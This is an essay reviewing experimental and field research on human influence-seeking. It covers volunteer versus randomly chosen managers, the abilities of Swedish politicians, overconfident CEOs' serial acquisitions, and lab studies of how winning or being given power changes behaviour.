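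The manager decided who worked on which type of problem and could change this at any time. She could look up how well each person had done on each type in individual tests before the session. Her screen also showed the team's score, but not which type of problem was holding it down. The workers could see only the score for the type they were working on, so she had to keep asking them for their scores. She also had her own problems to solve, and managers often got absorbed in them. She had to keep the workers motivated without offering them money, because they earned a fixed £33 however well the team did.

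Before the teamwork began, the researchers described the manager's role to everyone and asked them to rate how much they wanted it, from 1 to 10. The instructions said that managers and workers would earn the same on average, and encouraged people to choose the role that best fitted their skills. In 20 sessions, the third of participants who gave the highest ratings became managers. In the other 19, a lottery picked the managers. Participants did not know which rule applied to their session when they rated the role. The 90 lottery managers had given ratings across the whole scale, averaging 6, while almost half of the 96 volunteers had given a 10.

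A team may do well because its members are good at puzzles, so the researchers used the individual tests to predict each team's score. One standard deviation of puzzle skill in the manager raised the score by 0.21 standard deviations, and one standard deviation in the workers' average skill raised it by 0.27. If the manager's skill and the workers' average skill were both one standard deviation above average, we would expect the team to score 0.48 standard deviations above average. If it scored 0.70, the other 0.22 might be due to good management, but it might also be due to luck or to three people who happened to get along.

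For this reason, each manager led four teams in turn, with workers assigned at random, and the researchers averaged what was left over across the four. By this measure, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised her team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. The results of three of a manager's teams also helped predict the result of her fourth, which luck alone would not explain.

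### How the volunteers did

The volunteers' teams scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than the lottery managers' teams, with a standard error of 0.07. In a random pairing of one team of each kind, the volunteer's team would score higher about 46% of the time. Adjusting for the members' skills and other characteristics reduced the difference to about 0.10, roughly the drop expected if a team's average fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were one standard deviation lower.

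This is weak evidence that volunteers are worse managers. The unadjusted difference has a p-value of 0.09, and the true margin of error is probably wider than reported, because Weidmann and colleagues treated the 728 team results as independent. Most managers contributed four of those results, and the method of choosing managers varied only from session to session. The workers could also account for some of the difference. When the people keenest to manage were in charge, the workers were the less keen ones, and they may have behaved differently from workers in the lottery sessions.

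The evidence that volunteers had no large advantage is stronger. Based on the reported figures, the end of the 95% confidence interval most favorable to volunteers puts their teams only about 0.02 standard deviations ahead, or 0.04 after the adjustments.

Overconfidence may be part of the reason. After the last round, the managers rated their own performance against their peers', and the researchers compared these ratings with each manager's actual contribution. Those who had wanted to be in charge overrated themselves by 0.41 standard deviations more than those who had not. They seemed especially mistaken about their social skills. The more highly volunteers rated their people skills, the worse they tended to do on a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of −0.37). Volunteers who described themselves as outgoing also tended to be worse managers (−0.23), whereas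 this correlation was close to zero among lottery managers (−0.07).

The researchers suggest that overconfident managers pay too much attention to their own behavior and too little to their teammates. This is plausible, but they did not test whether overconfidence accounts for the volunteers' lower scores.

Self-selection could also have produced the negative correlation with being outgoing. Suppose people volunteer either because they are outgoing or because they are good at organizing others. A volunteer who isn't outgoing is then probably a good organizer, so the two qualities will be negatively related among volunteers even if they are unrelated in everyone else. However, this explanation only works if good organizers are more likely to volunteer, and then we would expect the volunteers to have done better than they did.

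### Which abilities mattered

The managers drawn by lot are a better guide to what makes a good manager because they were chosen at random. Of the 13 characteristics that the researchers examined, two predicted good management: fluid intelligence (correlation 0.22, p = 0.04) and economic decision-making, meaning skill at allocating limited resources (correlation 0.23, p = 0.03). These p-values are only modest evidence, because with 13 characteristics tested, some could appear predictive by chance. Extraversion, gender, work experience and skill at reading emotions did not predict good management.

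Good managers noticed when effort was going to waste. About 13% of teams finished with someone still working on a type of problem that was already far ahead and could no longer raise the team's score. Under managers one standard deviation above average, about 7% did. Their workers also solved problems faster.

Weidmann and colleagues estimate that managers chosen for their economic decision-making would be 0.7 standard deviations better than the volunteers. That estimate is probably too high, because they used the same 90 lottery managers to find the best predictor and to estimate the benefit of using it.

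### Wanting the job and being good at it

The traits that went with wanting the job were mostly different. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted rated their wish to manage about half a point higher on the ten-point scale, and the difference for willingness to take risks was nearly the same. The differences for fluid intelligence and economic decision-making were only about 0.2 points each and could easily be due to chance. At least some of the link between extraversion and power could therefore come from extraverts' greater wish to lead, which these participants reported before anyone had judged them. However, they described their personalities only after the session, when having managed might have influenced their answers.

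The volunteers thus wanted to lead before they had the role, and not just because they were good at it. If competence had been their main reason, they should have clearly outperformed the managers drawn by lot. An organization that relies on volunteers will get managers who want the job, but they may not manage any better. If people who want to lead also tend to want more influence than the job requires, its managers will be more influence-seeking than its staff, even if nobody in the firm prefers such candidates. Drawing lots would remove this self-selection. Testing all employees and inviting the best to apply would also remove it, and is closer to what the researchers recommend.

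The experiment does not show whether the wish was learned or inborn, because the participants already had many years of school and an average of two and a half years of work behind them.

Some volunteers may have had no taste for control. Managers earned £29, £33 or £37, depending on how one of their teams ranked, while workers always earned £33. Anyone who felt sure of finishing in the top 40% could expect to earn £4 more by managing, and anyone who disliked risk had a reason not to volunteer. Overconfidence and a tolerance for risk would be enough to make someone volunteer. Experiments in which people pay to keep control isolate the taste for it better.

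The volunteers also could not gain more influence during the session. A manager had two workers in every round, however well she did, and lost the role when the session ended.

### Promotions and store sales

The 2025 version of the paper adds two studies of real careers. For the first, the researchers found work histories on LinkedIn for 73 of the managers, whose average age was in the twenties. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the experiment received 0.16 more promotions a year, when the average manager received 0.25. Employers therefore seem to reward some of the ability that the experiment measured, though the sample is small and the researchers also counted a move to a similar job in a richer country as a promotion.

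Volunteers also listed more management skills on their LinkedIn profiles, an average of 4.1 compared with 2.4 for the lottery managers. An employer searching for those skills would be more likely to find the volunteers, even though they had managed no better in the experiment. But a longer list of skills is not evidence that the volunteers went on to gain more authority.

The second study covered a South American grocery chain. The researchers tracked sales as managers moved between stores and estimated that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a store's sales by 25%, or about $4.1 million a year. Economic decision-making again predicted good management, but fluid intelligence did not. This evidence is weaker than a lottery would provide because head office decided who moved where. The study also did not measure how much the store managers had wanted their jobs.

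### Swedish politicians and their brothers

In the volunteer sessions at Essex, the people keenest to manage got the job automatically. Politicians have to want the job and also be chosen for it. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) studied politicians in Sweden, where the army tested about 90% of men born between 1951 and 1980. The men were 18 or 19 at the time, before any political career.

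A written test gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and rated their potential for military leadership on the same scale. The rating covered social maturity, energy, initiative and emotional stability. The leadership figures therefore exclude roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of men.

| Group | Leadership score | Cognitive score | Father's income percentile |
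|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.3 | 5.1 | 52 |
| Candidates who won no council seat | 5.6 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Elected councillors | 5.9 | 6.0 | 51 |
| Mayors | 6.5 | 6.4 | 52 |
| Members of parliament | 6.8 | 6.7 | 60 |

About a quarter of the candidates for municipal councils won a seat, so the candidates as a whole averaged roughly 5.7 for leadership. Elected councillors scored 0.6 points higher than the population. Candidates as a whole already scored about 0.4 points higher than the population, and those who won seats scored another 0.2 above the candidate average. Mayors scored a further 0.6 points above councillors.

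These steps do not match the two filters exactly, because a candidate has to want to run and a party has to put him on its list. Likewise, a mayor must be willing to do politics full-time and needs the support of the largest party in the governing coalition.

Parties seem to do most of the selection by others. Swedish voters choose between ranked lists of candidates, and until 1998 each party's seats went strictly to the names at the top of its list. Voters have since been able to mark a preferred candidate, but only a handful of politicians have overtaken better-placed colleagues this way. Parties therefore still largely decide who fills the seats that voters give them. The candidates at the top of the lists had the highest scores, and Dal Bó and colleagues found signs that parties favored able candidates more strongly where elections were close.

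Voters have more say in Finland, where they vote for individual candidates. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, used similar tests of Finnish conscripts and found the same order, in which unsuccessful candidates did better on average than the population and elected politicians did better still.

Politicians could also be abler than average because rich families provide both a good education and the connections that win office. To check this, the Swedish researchers compared councillors with their own brothers. The average gap between them would be zero if family background explained everything, and as large as the gap between councillors and the population if it explained nothing. For leadership scores, the gap between brothers was 78% of the gap with the population. Councillors averaged 5.9 and the population 5.3,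 which would put the brothers at about 5.4. For cognitive scores, the figure was 70%.

Even the small advantage that the brothers shared may come from ability rather than connections. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so any process that picks able men will tend to pick men with fairly able brothers. The fathers' incomes are also evidence against privilege as the explanation, except perhaps for members of parliament. The comparison can't show whether the differences between brothers were inborn, since brothers also have different friends, teachers and experiences before they turn 18.

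The Essex researchers measured how well people did the job and found that volunteers were no better than people drawn by lot. The Swedish scores describe what politicians were like before they had the job, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Testing whether elected councillors govern better than a random group of citizens would require councils drawn by lot.

Money explains only part of why able Swedes enter politics. The leading local politicians were more able in municipalities that paid their mayors more, relative to local earnings. Yet most council seats are part-time and pay only for hours spent in meetings. Politicians whose parties had almost no chance of winning a full-time post still had clearly higher cognitive scores than other people in their municipality. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that these politicians must have had a strong motive besides pay. It may have been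 a wish for influence, but earlier interviews and surveys suggest that Swedish politicians are drawn by an interest in policy and by the company of other people in politics. The army psychologists' ratings of how well a young man could lead don't show how much he wanted to.

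## Chief executives who buy one company after another

When a chief executive buys another company, her authority grows on a known date, often by thousands of employees. The stock market's reaction also gives a measure of each purchase's value within days, whereas it might take years to tell whether a claims manager needed her extra staff. Acquisitions are therefore a good place to look for reinforcement among people who already have a lot of power.

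The usual measure is the announcement effect, which is the change in the buyer's share price around the day a deal becomes public, minus the change investors would have expected without the deal. Suppose a company worth $10 billion announces a purchase, and over three days its shares fall by 1% while the market rises by 0.5%. The announcement effect is −1.5%, which means its shareholders are $150 million worse off than if the shares had moved with the market. This measure reflects investors' forecast of how the deal will turn out, which may be wrong. It can also reflect what they infer about the buyer. For example, if a company pays with newly issued shares, investors may suspect that its managers consider those shares overpriced.

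### First deals and later deals

Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, traced the acquisitions that individual chief executives made over their careers. The study covered purchases of one listed US company by another, up to 2002. Its starting year is given as 1985 in a summary from the journal's publisher, *Are overconfident CEOs born or made? asks Management Insights study* (2008), but as 1980 in a press release on Newswise.

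First deals had an announcement effect of about zero, while later deals averaged −1.5%. The better an executive's earlier acquisitions had performed, the more likely she was to buy again. Yet earlier success did not reduce the losses on later deals. Executives also bought more of their own company's stock, net of sales, before later deals than before first ones.

Billett and Qian explain this pattern by self-attribution bias, the tendency to credit success too much to one's own skill and too little to luck. In their account, an executive whose first deal happens to turn out well concludes that she is good at acquisitions and goes on to make deals that a more modest person would turn down. She invests her own money because she believes in the deals.

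A simple calculation shows how this bias can make an executive more confident as she gains experience, even if she becomes no more skilled. Suppose each deal has a 50% chance of success whoever makes it. An executive estimates her own chance by dividing her successes by all her deals, and she starts as if she had already seen one success and one failure. After ten successes and ten failures, an unbiased executive has counted 11 successes in 22 deals and still estimates 50%. An executive who ignores five of her failures because she attributes them to bad luck has counted 11 successes and 6 failures, so she estimates about 65%.

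In Billett and Qian's results, chief executives whose acquisitions succeeded went on to buy more companies, but their later deals were no better. This is closer to reinforcement than to learning how to judge deals, because someone who learned from a good acquisition what makes a good target should choose better the next time.

The evidence for bias comes from the losses on later deals and from the executives' purchases of their own stock. The greater readiness to buy again does not show bias by itself, because even the unbiased executive would raise her estimate from 50% to 67% after a single success.

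Billett and Qian also suggest that whether an acquisition succeeds is probably a matter of chance, since some buyers' shares did well afterwards and others' did badly. But we would also expect mixed results if some executives were good at acquisitions and others were not.

### Overconfidence as a lasting trait

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, treated overconfidence mainly as a difference between executives. They studied 394 large US companies between 1980 and 1994 and measured chief executives' overconfidence by how they handled their stock options, which are rights to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. A cautious executive should use an option and sell the shares once the price has risen far enough, because her job and much of her wealth already depend on the company. They classified executives as overconfident if they ever kept an option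 into its final year when the shares were already at least 40% above the fixed price.

These executives made at least one acquisition in 108 of their 662 years in the data (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 years (11%) for the others, so their odds of an acquisition were 65% higher. Their announcement effects averaged −0.90%, against −0.12% for the others. On average, they would have earned more by exercising their options earlier and investing the money in a stock index, so they do not seem to have known something that investors didn't.

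Wayne Huizenga of Blockbuster held stock options into the last year before they expired and made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott, who ran Marriott International for all 15 years of the study, did neither. At Colgate-Palmolive, Keith Crane made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held on to his options and made four acquisitions in the next 11 years. Colgate bought more companies when a different person took over, so the change came through selection.

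The main classification covers an executive's whole time in the job, so it cannot show whether her confidence grew. A second measure can, because it applies only from the first time an executive fails to use an option with five years left when the share price is at least 67% above the option's fixed price. Huizenga made four acquisitions in the three years before he met this test and three in the five years after. If his early deals made him overconfident, they did not make him buy faster. But one case proves little, and he may have been overconfident long before he met the test.

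The two accounts are compatible. In an earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Tate (2004) describe how people who expect to succeed credit good outcomes to themselves and bad ones to chance, which makes them more confident still. But the accounts make different predictions about first deals:

| Explanation | An executive's first deal | Her later deals | Her own stock before later deals |
|---|---|---|---|
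| She credits success to skill | No worse than other people's | Worse, especially after a success | She buys more than before |
| She was always overconfident | Already poor | About as poor as the first | She buys or holds a lot throughout |
| Good targets run out | Good | Less good, but she stops before making a loss | She has no reason to buy more |
| Investors anticipate her deals | A full price reaction | A smaller reaction in the same direction | She has no reason to buy more |

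### Who gets to a second deal

The average of zero for first deals could hide a group of executives who were overconfident all along, so it is weaker evidence for the first explanation than it seems. Suppose 100 executives each make a first deal. Eighty are sensible, with an average announcement effect of 0.3%, and twenty are overconfident, with an average of −1.2%. The average for all 100 is zero. If all the overconfident executives and ten of the sensible ones buy again, and their deals are no better or worse than before, the average for second deals is −0.7%. The average falls because overconfident executives make up a larger share of the buyers, even though no executive has changed. The overconfident executives may also have been keen buyers of their own companies' stock from the beginning, so the increase in stock purchases before later deals does not rule out this change in the mix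 of buyers.

One remedy is to leave out executives who bought only once and compare the repeat buyers' first deals with their later ones, but luck can distort that comparison. Suppose every deal has an expected effect of −1%, and luck adds or subtracts two percentage points with equal probability, so half of first deals come out at +1% and half at −3%. If all the lucky executives buy again but only a third of the unlucky ones do, the repeat buyers' first deals will average zero and their second deals −1%, even though, again, no executive has changed. Billett and Qian's finding that success encourages another deal makes this a real concern. Averaging everyone's first deals would remove this distortion but bring back the problem of the hidden group.

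In *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-Attribution Bias*, Doukas and Petmezas compared repeat buyers' first deals with their fifth and later deals within three years, using British acquisitions of private companies between 1980 and 2004. The buyers' share prices responded less favorably to the announcements of later deals, and the shares also did worse in the long run after them. The decline remained after a statistical correction for the kind of company that chooses to make many acquisitions. These results support Billett and Qian's account in another country and type of deal, although lucky first deals could still explain part of the decline.

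Doukas and Petmezas also defined overconfident managers as those who made at least five acquisitions in three years, so their data cannot show that overconfidence leads to more acquisitions.

Boards and rival companies also affect who gets to buy again. A board may dismiss an executive whose first acquisition goes badly or refuse to approve a second. Nnadi and Tanna, in *Are serial acquirers good targets for acquisition?*, found that companies with a record of badly received acquisitions were more likely to become takeover targets themselves. This could explain why successful buyers buy more even if success does not affect their confidence, since the unsuccessful ones can no longer buy. It does not explain why later deals are worse, because removing bad buyers should make later deals better on average.

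Success may also make acquisitions easier to pay for. Malmendier and Tate found in most of their analyses that companies were more likely to make an acquisition after a year of high stock returns. It is hard to separate the effect of success on an executive from its effect on her budget without assigning success at random, as some experiments do.

### Fewer good targets and fewer surprises

An executive who buys the best available company first will have to choose her second from what is left, so her deals will get worse even if her judgement doesn't. Learning can also reduce her shareholders' profit from each deal, because as she gets better at valuing companies, she can safely bid closer to what they are worth. *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2009) showed in a theoretical model that when rational executives learn from their deals, the stock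 market's reaction to their announcements should become less favourable from one deal to the next. Such a decline is therefore not enough to show that an executive is overconfident.

But a rational executive acting for her shareholders should stop buying once the next deal is likely to lose money. This explanation would fit a fall from 2% to 0.5% well, but it doesn't fit the actual fall from zero to −1.5% unless investors were wrong about the deals or were reacting to news about the buyer.

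Aktas and colleagues also tested the idea on real acquisitions in *Corporate serial acquisitions* (2007). Announcement effects declined from deal to deal among executives who were probably rational but rose among those who were probably overconfident. This is hard to reconcile with Billett and Qian's account, under which overconfident executives should get worse. Perhaps the overconfident executives overpaid at first and then learned from it. Consistent with this, the same researchers found in *Serial acquirer bidding* (2011) that executives consider investors' reactions to their previous deals when they bid again.

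Another possibility is that investors see the later deals coming. If a company buys other companies every few months, its share price already includes some of the value that investors expect from the next purchase. Macias, Rau and Stouraitis (2022), in *Acquirer Types and M&A Puzzles*, estimated how much this matters. If investors expect λ deals over a period and each is worth V, the share price includes λV before any announcement. An announcement tells them that there will be at least one deal, which raises the expected number to λ/(1 − e^−λ). The price moves only by the difference, so

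value of the deal = observed price change × (e^λ − 1)/λ

For a company that rarely makes acquisitions, with λ at 0.1, a deal worth $100 million raises the company's market value by about $95 million when it is announced. For the most frequent buyers, whose average λ is 1.94, the same deal raises it by only about $33 million.

In this model, anticipation can therefore shrink the share-price gain from announcing a good deal, but can't turn it into a loss. If investors expect a company to make bad acquisitions, its announcement effects will understate the losses. Billett and Qian found signs that investors anticipate later deals, so the true cost of those deals may be more than 1.5%. However, the model assumes that all of a company's deals are equally valuable. If investors expected a better target than the one the executive chose, the share price could fall even though the deal is worth making.

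Macias and colleagues applied the correction to 55,482 acquisitions by US companies between 1989 and 2018, including many purchases of small private firms. Companies that almost never stop buying, which they call marathoners, were 17.5% of the buyers and made about 60% of the acquisitions. Marathoners' announcement effects declined from deal to deal, but the decline disappeared after the correction. Large deals by less frequent buyers still got worse after it. Billett and Qian's explanation may therefore fit companies that make a few big acquisitions better than companies that buy constantly.

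The marathoners also differed from other buyers when they made their first acquisition. They were larger and more profitable, and spent less on research relative to their size. Their announcement effects were lower from the beginning. Much of the difference between constant and occasional buyers therefore existed before any acquisition could have reinforced buying. However, these are differences between companies, and a company may change its chief executive several times in 30 years.

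Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro (2025), in *Why Are Serial Acquirers Different in the US?*, also found lasting differences between buyers. In the United States, investors tended to react to a company's later acquisitions as they had to its earlier ones, whether well or badly, which counts against the idea that the results of acquisitions are just chance. Outside the United States the pattern largely disappeared, except in high technology and in purchases of listed companies. The researchers found little evidence that anticipation or overconfidence explained the difference between countries, but they inferred overconfidence from rising share prices and high valuations, which can have many other causes.

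Morillon (2021), in *Serial acquirers and decreasing returns*, found that the decline happens mostly within bursts of acquisitions. Overconfidence from earlier success could explain this if it wears off during a pause. But investors are also most likely to expect another deal in the middle of a burst, and a company still absorbing its last purchase may handle the next one badly.

### Empire as aim or side effect

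An executive who buys companies because she enjoys running a bigger one should know that the acquisitions hurt shareholders, which gives her a reason to sell some of her own stock before the announcement. Billett and Qian found that executives bought stock instead, and conclude that they probably believed their acquisitions would benefit shareholders. Malmendier and Tate reason similarly about executives who hold on to their stock options. In both accounts, the company grows as a side effect of the executive's overconfidence.

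The executives' purchases of their own companies' stock are good evidence of what they believed, but weaker evidence of their motives. An executive who enjoys running a large company may easily persuade herself that the next acquisition will be profitable, and so buy the stock in good faith while still wanting control.

Malmendier and Tate's data also contain some signs of ordinary empire-building. Smaller boards are usually thought to supervise executives better, and among companies with plenty of spare cash, those with boards of 12 or fewer members made fewer acquisitions. Board size made no such difference where cash was short. If executives were only making honest mistakes, it is less clear why supervision would matter most where there was money to spend, although a good board might also talk an executive out of an honest mistake.

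The overconfident executives were especially likely to buy companies in other industries. Their odds of doing so were about 2.5 times those of other executives, compared with 1.7 times for purchases within their own industry. Only the first figure was statistically significant, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. We would expect someone who overrates her general ability as a manager to buy into unfamiliar industries, but we would expect the same of someone who wants to be in charge of more things.

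Growth by acquisition is not always influence-seeking. After the correction for anticipation, the marathoners' deals raised the value of their companies by about 1.1% on average, so a large part of their expansion was probably worthwhile. But acquisitions that lose money give an executive more control than her job requires, even if she believes the job requires it. If earlier success led her to make them, reinforcement increased her influence-seeking whether or not she wanted influence.

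Researchers could test whether confidence or a taste for control drives these acquisitions by looking at what successful buyers do when the two would lead to different choices. An executive who is sure that investors undervalue her company has a good reason to buy back its shares, but a buyback uses up cash she could spend on expansion. If success with acquisitions also led to more buybacks, confidence would be the better explanation. If it led only to investments that made the company larger, a taste for control would look more likely.

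## Wins and power handed out by chance

Chief executives who buy again after a successful first acquisition may have differed from the start from those who stop, because that first success was not assigned at random. In an experiment, researchers can assign wins and authority at random. If the winners or leaders then behave differently from the other participants by more than chance would explain, selection cannot be the reason.

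Wins are harder to assign at random than roles, because people usually win by being better. Experimenters get around this by comparing people who did equally well. Suppose two students each solve ten sums in a contest. If one is randomly matched with an opponent who solved eight and the other with an opponent who solved twelve, the first wins and the second loses only because of the draw.

### Equal scores, different results

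*The Impact of Losing in a Competition* (Buser, 2014) used this method with 202 students in Amsterdam. Each student competed against a random opponent to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could in four minutes. The winner stood to get €2 per correct answer and the loser nothing. All the students then learned their score, but only two thirds learned whether they had won.

For the next round, each student chose a target between 1 and 20. A student who chose 10 earned €10 for solving at least ten sums and nothing for solving fewer. A draw at the end decided which of the two rounds counted for payment, so students could not use the second round to win back a loss or gamble with winnings from the first.

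Among students with equal scores, the losers aimed about half a point higher than the winners, the opposite of what we would expect if success simply made people more ambitious. The difference was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, with a p-value of about 0.04. Male losers aimed almost a full point higher than male winners, while female losers and winners chose nearly the same targets. Buser mentions earlier research in which angry people took more risks, but did not measure the students' mood.

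Winning improved performance in the second round, when winners solved about 0.8 more sums than losers who had started with the same score. Students who had not learned their result did about as well as the losers, so the gap seems to come from winners doing better rather than losers giving up. The gap was about 1.7 sums among women and close to zero among men. Losers had higher targets and lower scores than winners, so they were 17 percentage points less likely to reach their target.

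These results are consistent with reinforcement in the narrow sense. The students had been rewarded for adding numbers, and the winners went on to add numbers better. None of them had chosen a target before the contest, so winning could not have reinforced choosing a high one. But the results count against the broader idea that success in one thing makes people reach for more in general. That idea is needed to explain why a claims manager who gets two extra staff then wants a seat on the software committee.

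### Whether to compete again

Piasenti, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Does Unfairness Hurt Women?*, found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Their 2,086 participants, adults in the United States and Britain, counted the zeros in small tables of zeros and ones for 90 seconds at a time. After a contest against an earlier participant's score, they learned whether they had won. They then chose their pay for the last round, either £0.15 per table, or £0.30 per table if they beat a new opponent and nothing otherwise.

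Among men, 60% of winners chose to compete again, compared with 19% of losers. Among women, the figures were 52% and 16%. Comparing people with equal scores in an earlier round gave similar gaps of 43 percentage points for men and 36 for women.

Much of this could be sensible calculation. Competing pays double, so a participant who doesn't mind risk should compete if her chance of winning is above one half. If she has no idea how good she is, she should raise her estimate of that chance from 50% to 67% after one win, just as the unbiased chief executive does after one successful deal, and lower it to 33% after one loss. A single result can therefore determine whether she should compete.

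Buser's students had no such reason to respond. To choose a target, a student needed to know how many sums she could solve, and she already knew her own score, so her opponent's score was irrelevant.

Piasenti and colleagues tested how much this information mattered by making some contests unfair. The better performer won these only 75% of the time, and participants knew it. That is equivalent to settling half the contests on merit and half by a coin toss, so a win should raise a participant's estimate only half as far as in a fair contest, to about 58%. Men responded about half as strongly, with a gap of 20 points between winners and losers, but the gap for women was still 36 points.

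In a further version of the unfair contest, participants also learned their true rank and whether they had deserved to win. This is close to an ideal test of reinforcement, because winners and losers of equal ability had the same information and differed only in luck. Winning now made women 17 percentage points more likely to compete again, but men only 3 points more likely, which is indistinguishable from zero. The men's behavior therefore looks mostly like calculation, while for the women something about winning or losing mattered in itself. This contrast is uncertain, because the margin of error on the men's figure is about 12 points either way and the difference between the sexes was only borderline significant.

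Changes in the women's beliefs about their own rank do not explain their reaction. After hearing the result of an unfair contest, women revised their guesses about their rank by about six places out of 100 and men by about seven or eight, yet the result affected the women's choices more.

### A die in place of a round

An early win can also make later wins more likely because it puts the winner closer to the prize. Suppose two equally good players compete for $20 in a best-of-three contest, and each expects to put $2 worth of effort into a deciding third round. Each has an even chance of winning that round, so reaching it is worth 20/2 − 2 = $8 to each of them. In the second round, the leader gets $20 if she wins and a position worth $8 if she loses, so she is playing for the $12 difference. Her opponent gets a position worth $8 if he wins and nothing if he loses, so he is playing for $8.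 She therefore has good reason to work harder than he does, even if winning the first round didn't change her state of mind.

In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page separated this strategic incentive from any psychological effect by letting a simulated die decide one of the rounds. If the die decides the third round, nobody has to work in it, so reaching it is worth $10 and both players have $10 at stake in the second round. Any remaining effect of winning the first round must then come from something other than the strategic incentive. If the die decides the first round, the strategic incentive remains, but the winner has no achievement to be proud of.

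The players were students in Australia who typed 20-character strings backwards for up to ten minutes a round. They could stop early and keep some money. A player's chance of winning a round was her share of the strings the pair completed, so 22 strings against 18 gave her a 55% chance. Because chance decided each round, the researchers could compare winners and losers who had nearly the same odds.

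| How the rounds were decided | Extra strings typed in round two after winning round one | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Players competed in all three | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| A die decided round three | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| A die decided round one | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| A die decided round three, and players saw each other's full results | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Players typed about 20 strings in an average round, so the effects in the top two rows are substantial. Winning helped even without the strategic incentive, but a win decided by a die had no detectable effect. Descamps and colleagues conclude that the effect of winning is psychological and probably due to confidence. A win raised players' estimates of their own chances in the next round by 15 to 19 percentage points when they knew only who had won, but by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant, when they saw the full results.

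With about 50 students in each version, the comparisons between rows provide much weaker evidence than the conclusions suggest. The standard error on the difference between 2.9 and 1.5 is about 2.1, so full information may not have reduced the effect at all. The experiment could also have missed a strategic effect of three strings in the version where a die decided the first round.

These experiments fit together fairly well if people respond to a win mainly because of what they learn from it. People can learn from a win how good their rivals are, which matters when deciding whether to compete again. Buser's students learned nothing new from winning about their own ability, which is what the right target depends on. In the typing contest, players who won without seeing the scores had reason to think they were better than their opponent. Chief executives who take a lucky first acquisition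 as proof of their skill may be making a similar inference from worse information.

Information does not explain all of these results. Buser's winners improved although they knew their scores, and the women in Piasenti's experiment responded to results they knew were luck. These two effects are the best candidates for reinforcement that works without calculation. But the students and online workers who won gained no control over anyone, so a change in their desire to compete is at most indirect evidence about influence-seeking.

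### Followers and options assigned by lot

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people power over other people's pay. A leader chose among a few ways of dividing money, and the followers had to accept the choice. The researchers varied power in two ways, by the number of followers and by the number of options. In their longer experiment, the options paid the following points, with 100 points worth $2:

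| Option | Leader | Follower, if there is one | Each follower, if there are three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Equal shares | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Antisocial | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very antisocial (most powerful leaders only) | 250 | not available | 10 |

Whenever a leader moves from the default to an antisocial option, the followers together lose six points for every five she gains. The leader's instructions called the options by neutral names such as "option 3".

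The researchers first ran a version with a single decision among 478 business students in Switzerland. They picked 162 of them at random as leaders, and chance also decided whether a leader had one follower or three, and three options or four. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was matched with whom. The estimated probability that a leader chose an antisocial option was:

| | Three options | Four options |
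|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The leaders with three followers had done nothing to get them, so the difference can't be due to selfish people tending to rise. This is the cleanest evidence so far that holding power changes what people do.

In the longer experiment, with 240 students, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. The researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should choose, and told the leaders the results before they started. About 81% said the default, 16% equal shares and 3% the antisocial option. Every leader began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and in the third they also received the very antisocial option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

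| Chance of choosing an antisocial option all five times | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders who did not | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Leaders who gained power also broke their own stated standards more often. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 19% of those who gained power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 47% of those whose power stayed the same. Some of that gap may be due to chance in who was assigned more power, since the leaders who were about to gain it already behaved somewhat worse in the first stage, when everyone had the same power. The change from stage to stage is therefore a safer comparison. That change was modest when leaders gained followers (p = 0.06) and large when they gained the new option.

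### Opportunity, learning or biology

Perhaps the leaders just had better opportunities, and power did not change them. The antisocial option gave a leader 50 points more than the default, and the very antisocial option gave her 150 more. Someone who would not break a promise for the smaller gain may break it for one three times as large.

Bendahan and colleagues' own model leaves no room for this. It describes a leader's satisfaction as

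L + l·x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

Here L is her starting pay, x is how much she takes, l is what she gains per unit taken, and n is the most that other people consider acceptable. Her discomfort for each unit beyond n is c(p), which shrinks as her power p grows. She breaks the norm only if l is larger than c(p). In this model a bigger option does not tempt an honest leader, because taking three times as much beyond the norm brings three times the discomfort. If the new option makes more leaders break the norm, power must have reduced their discomfort per unit, c(p).

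But discomfort doesn't have to grow in proportion to the amount taken. Suppose breaking the norm feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points, no matter how much she takes. She will refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, even though her conscience hasn't changed.

Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that adding followers makes the antisocial option easier to justify, because three people lose 20 points each instead of one person losing 60. They deliberately kept the leader's gain from that option the same however many followers there were, since otherwise leaders with more followers would also have stood to earn more. To learn whether power changes the person, they suggest leaving a leader's dealings with one follower exactly as they are and giving the leader extra followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then treated the original follower worse, better opportunities could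 not explain it.

Learning over the rounds is a less likely explanation. Every antisocial choice paid, so if the payoff reinforced the choice, leaders with constant power should have drifted towards it over 15 decisions, but they did not. Power also had a clear effect in the single-decision experiment, where leaders had no earlier rounds to learn from. This is still a weak test of reinforcement, because 15 decisions in one session are very few compared with a career. The researchers also did not include a group that held the greatest power from the start, which would have shown whether people with a lot of power become more antisocial with practice.

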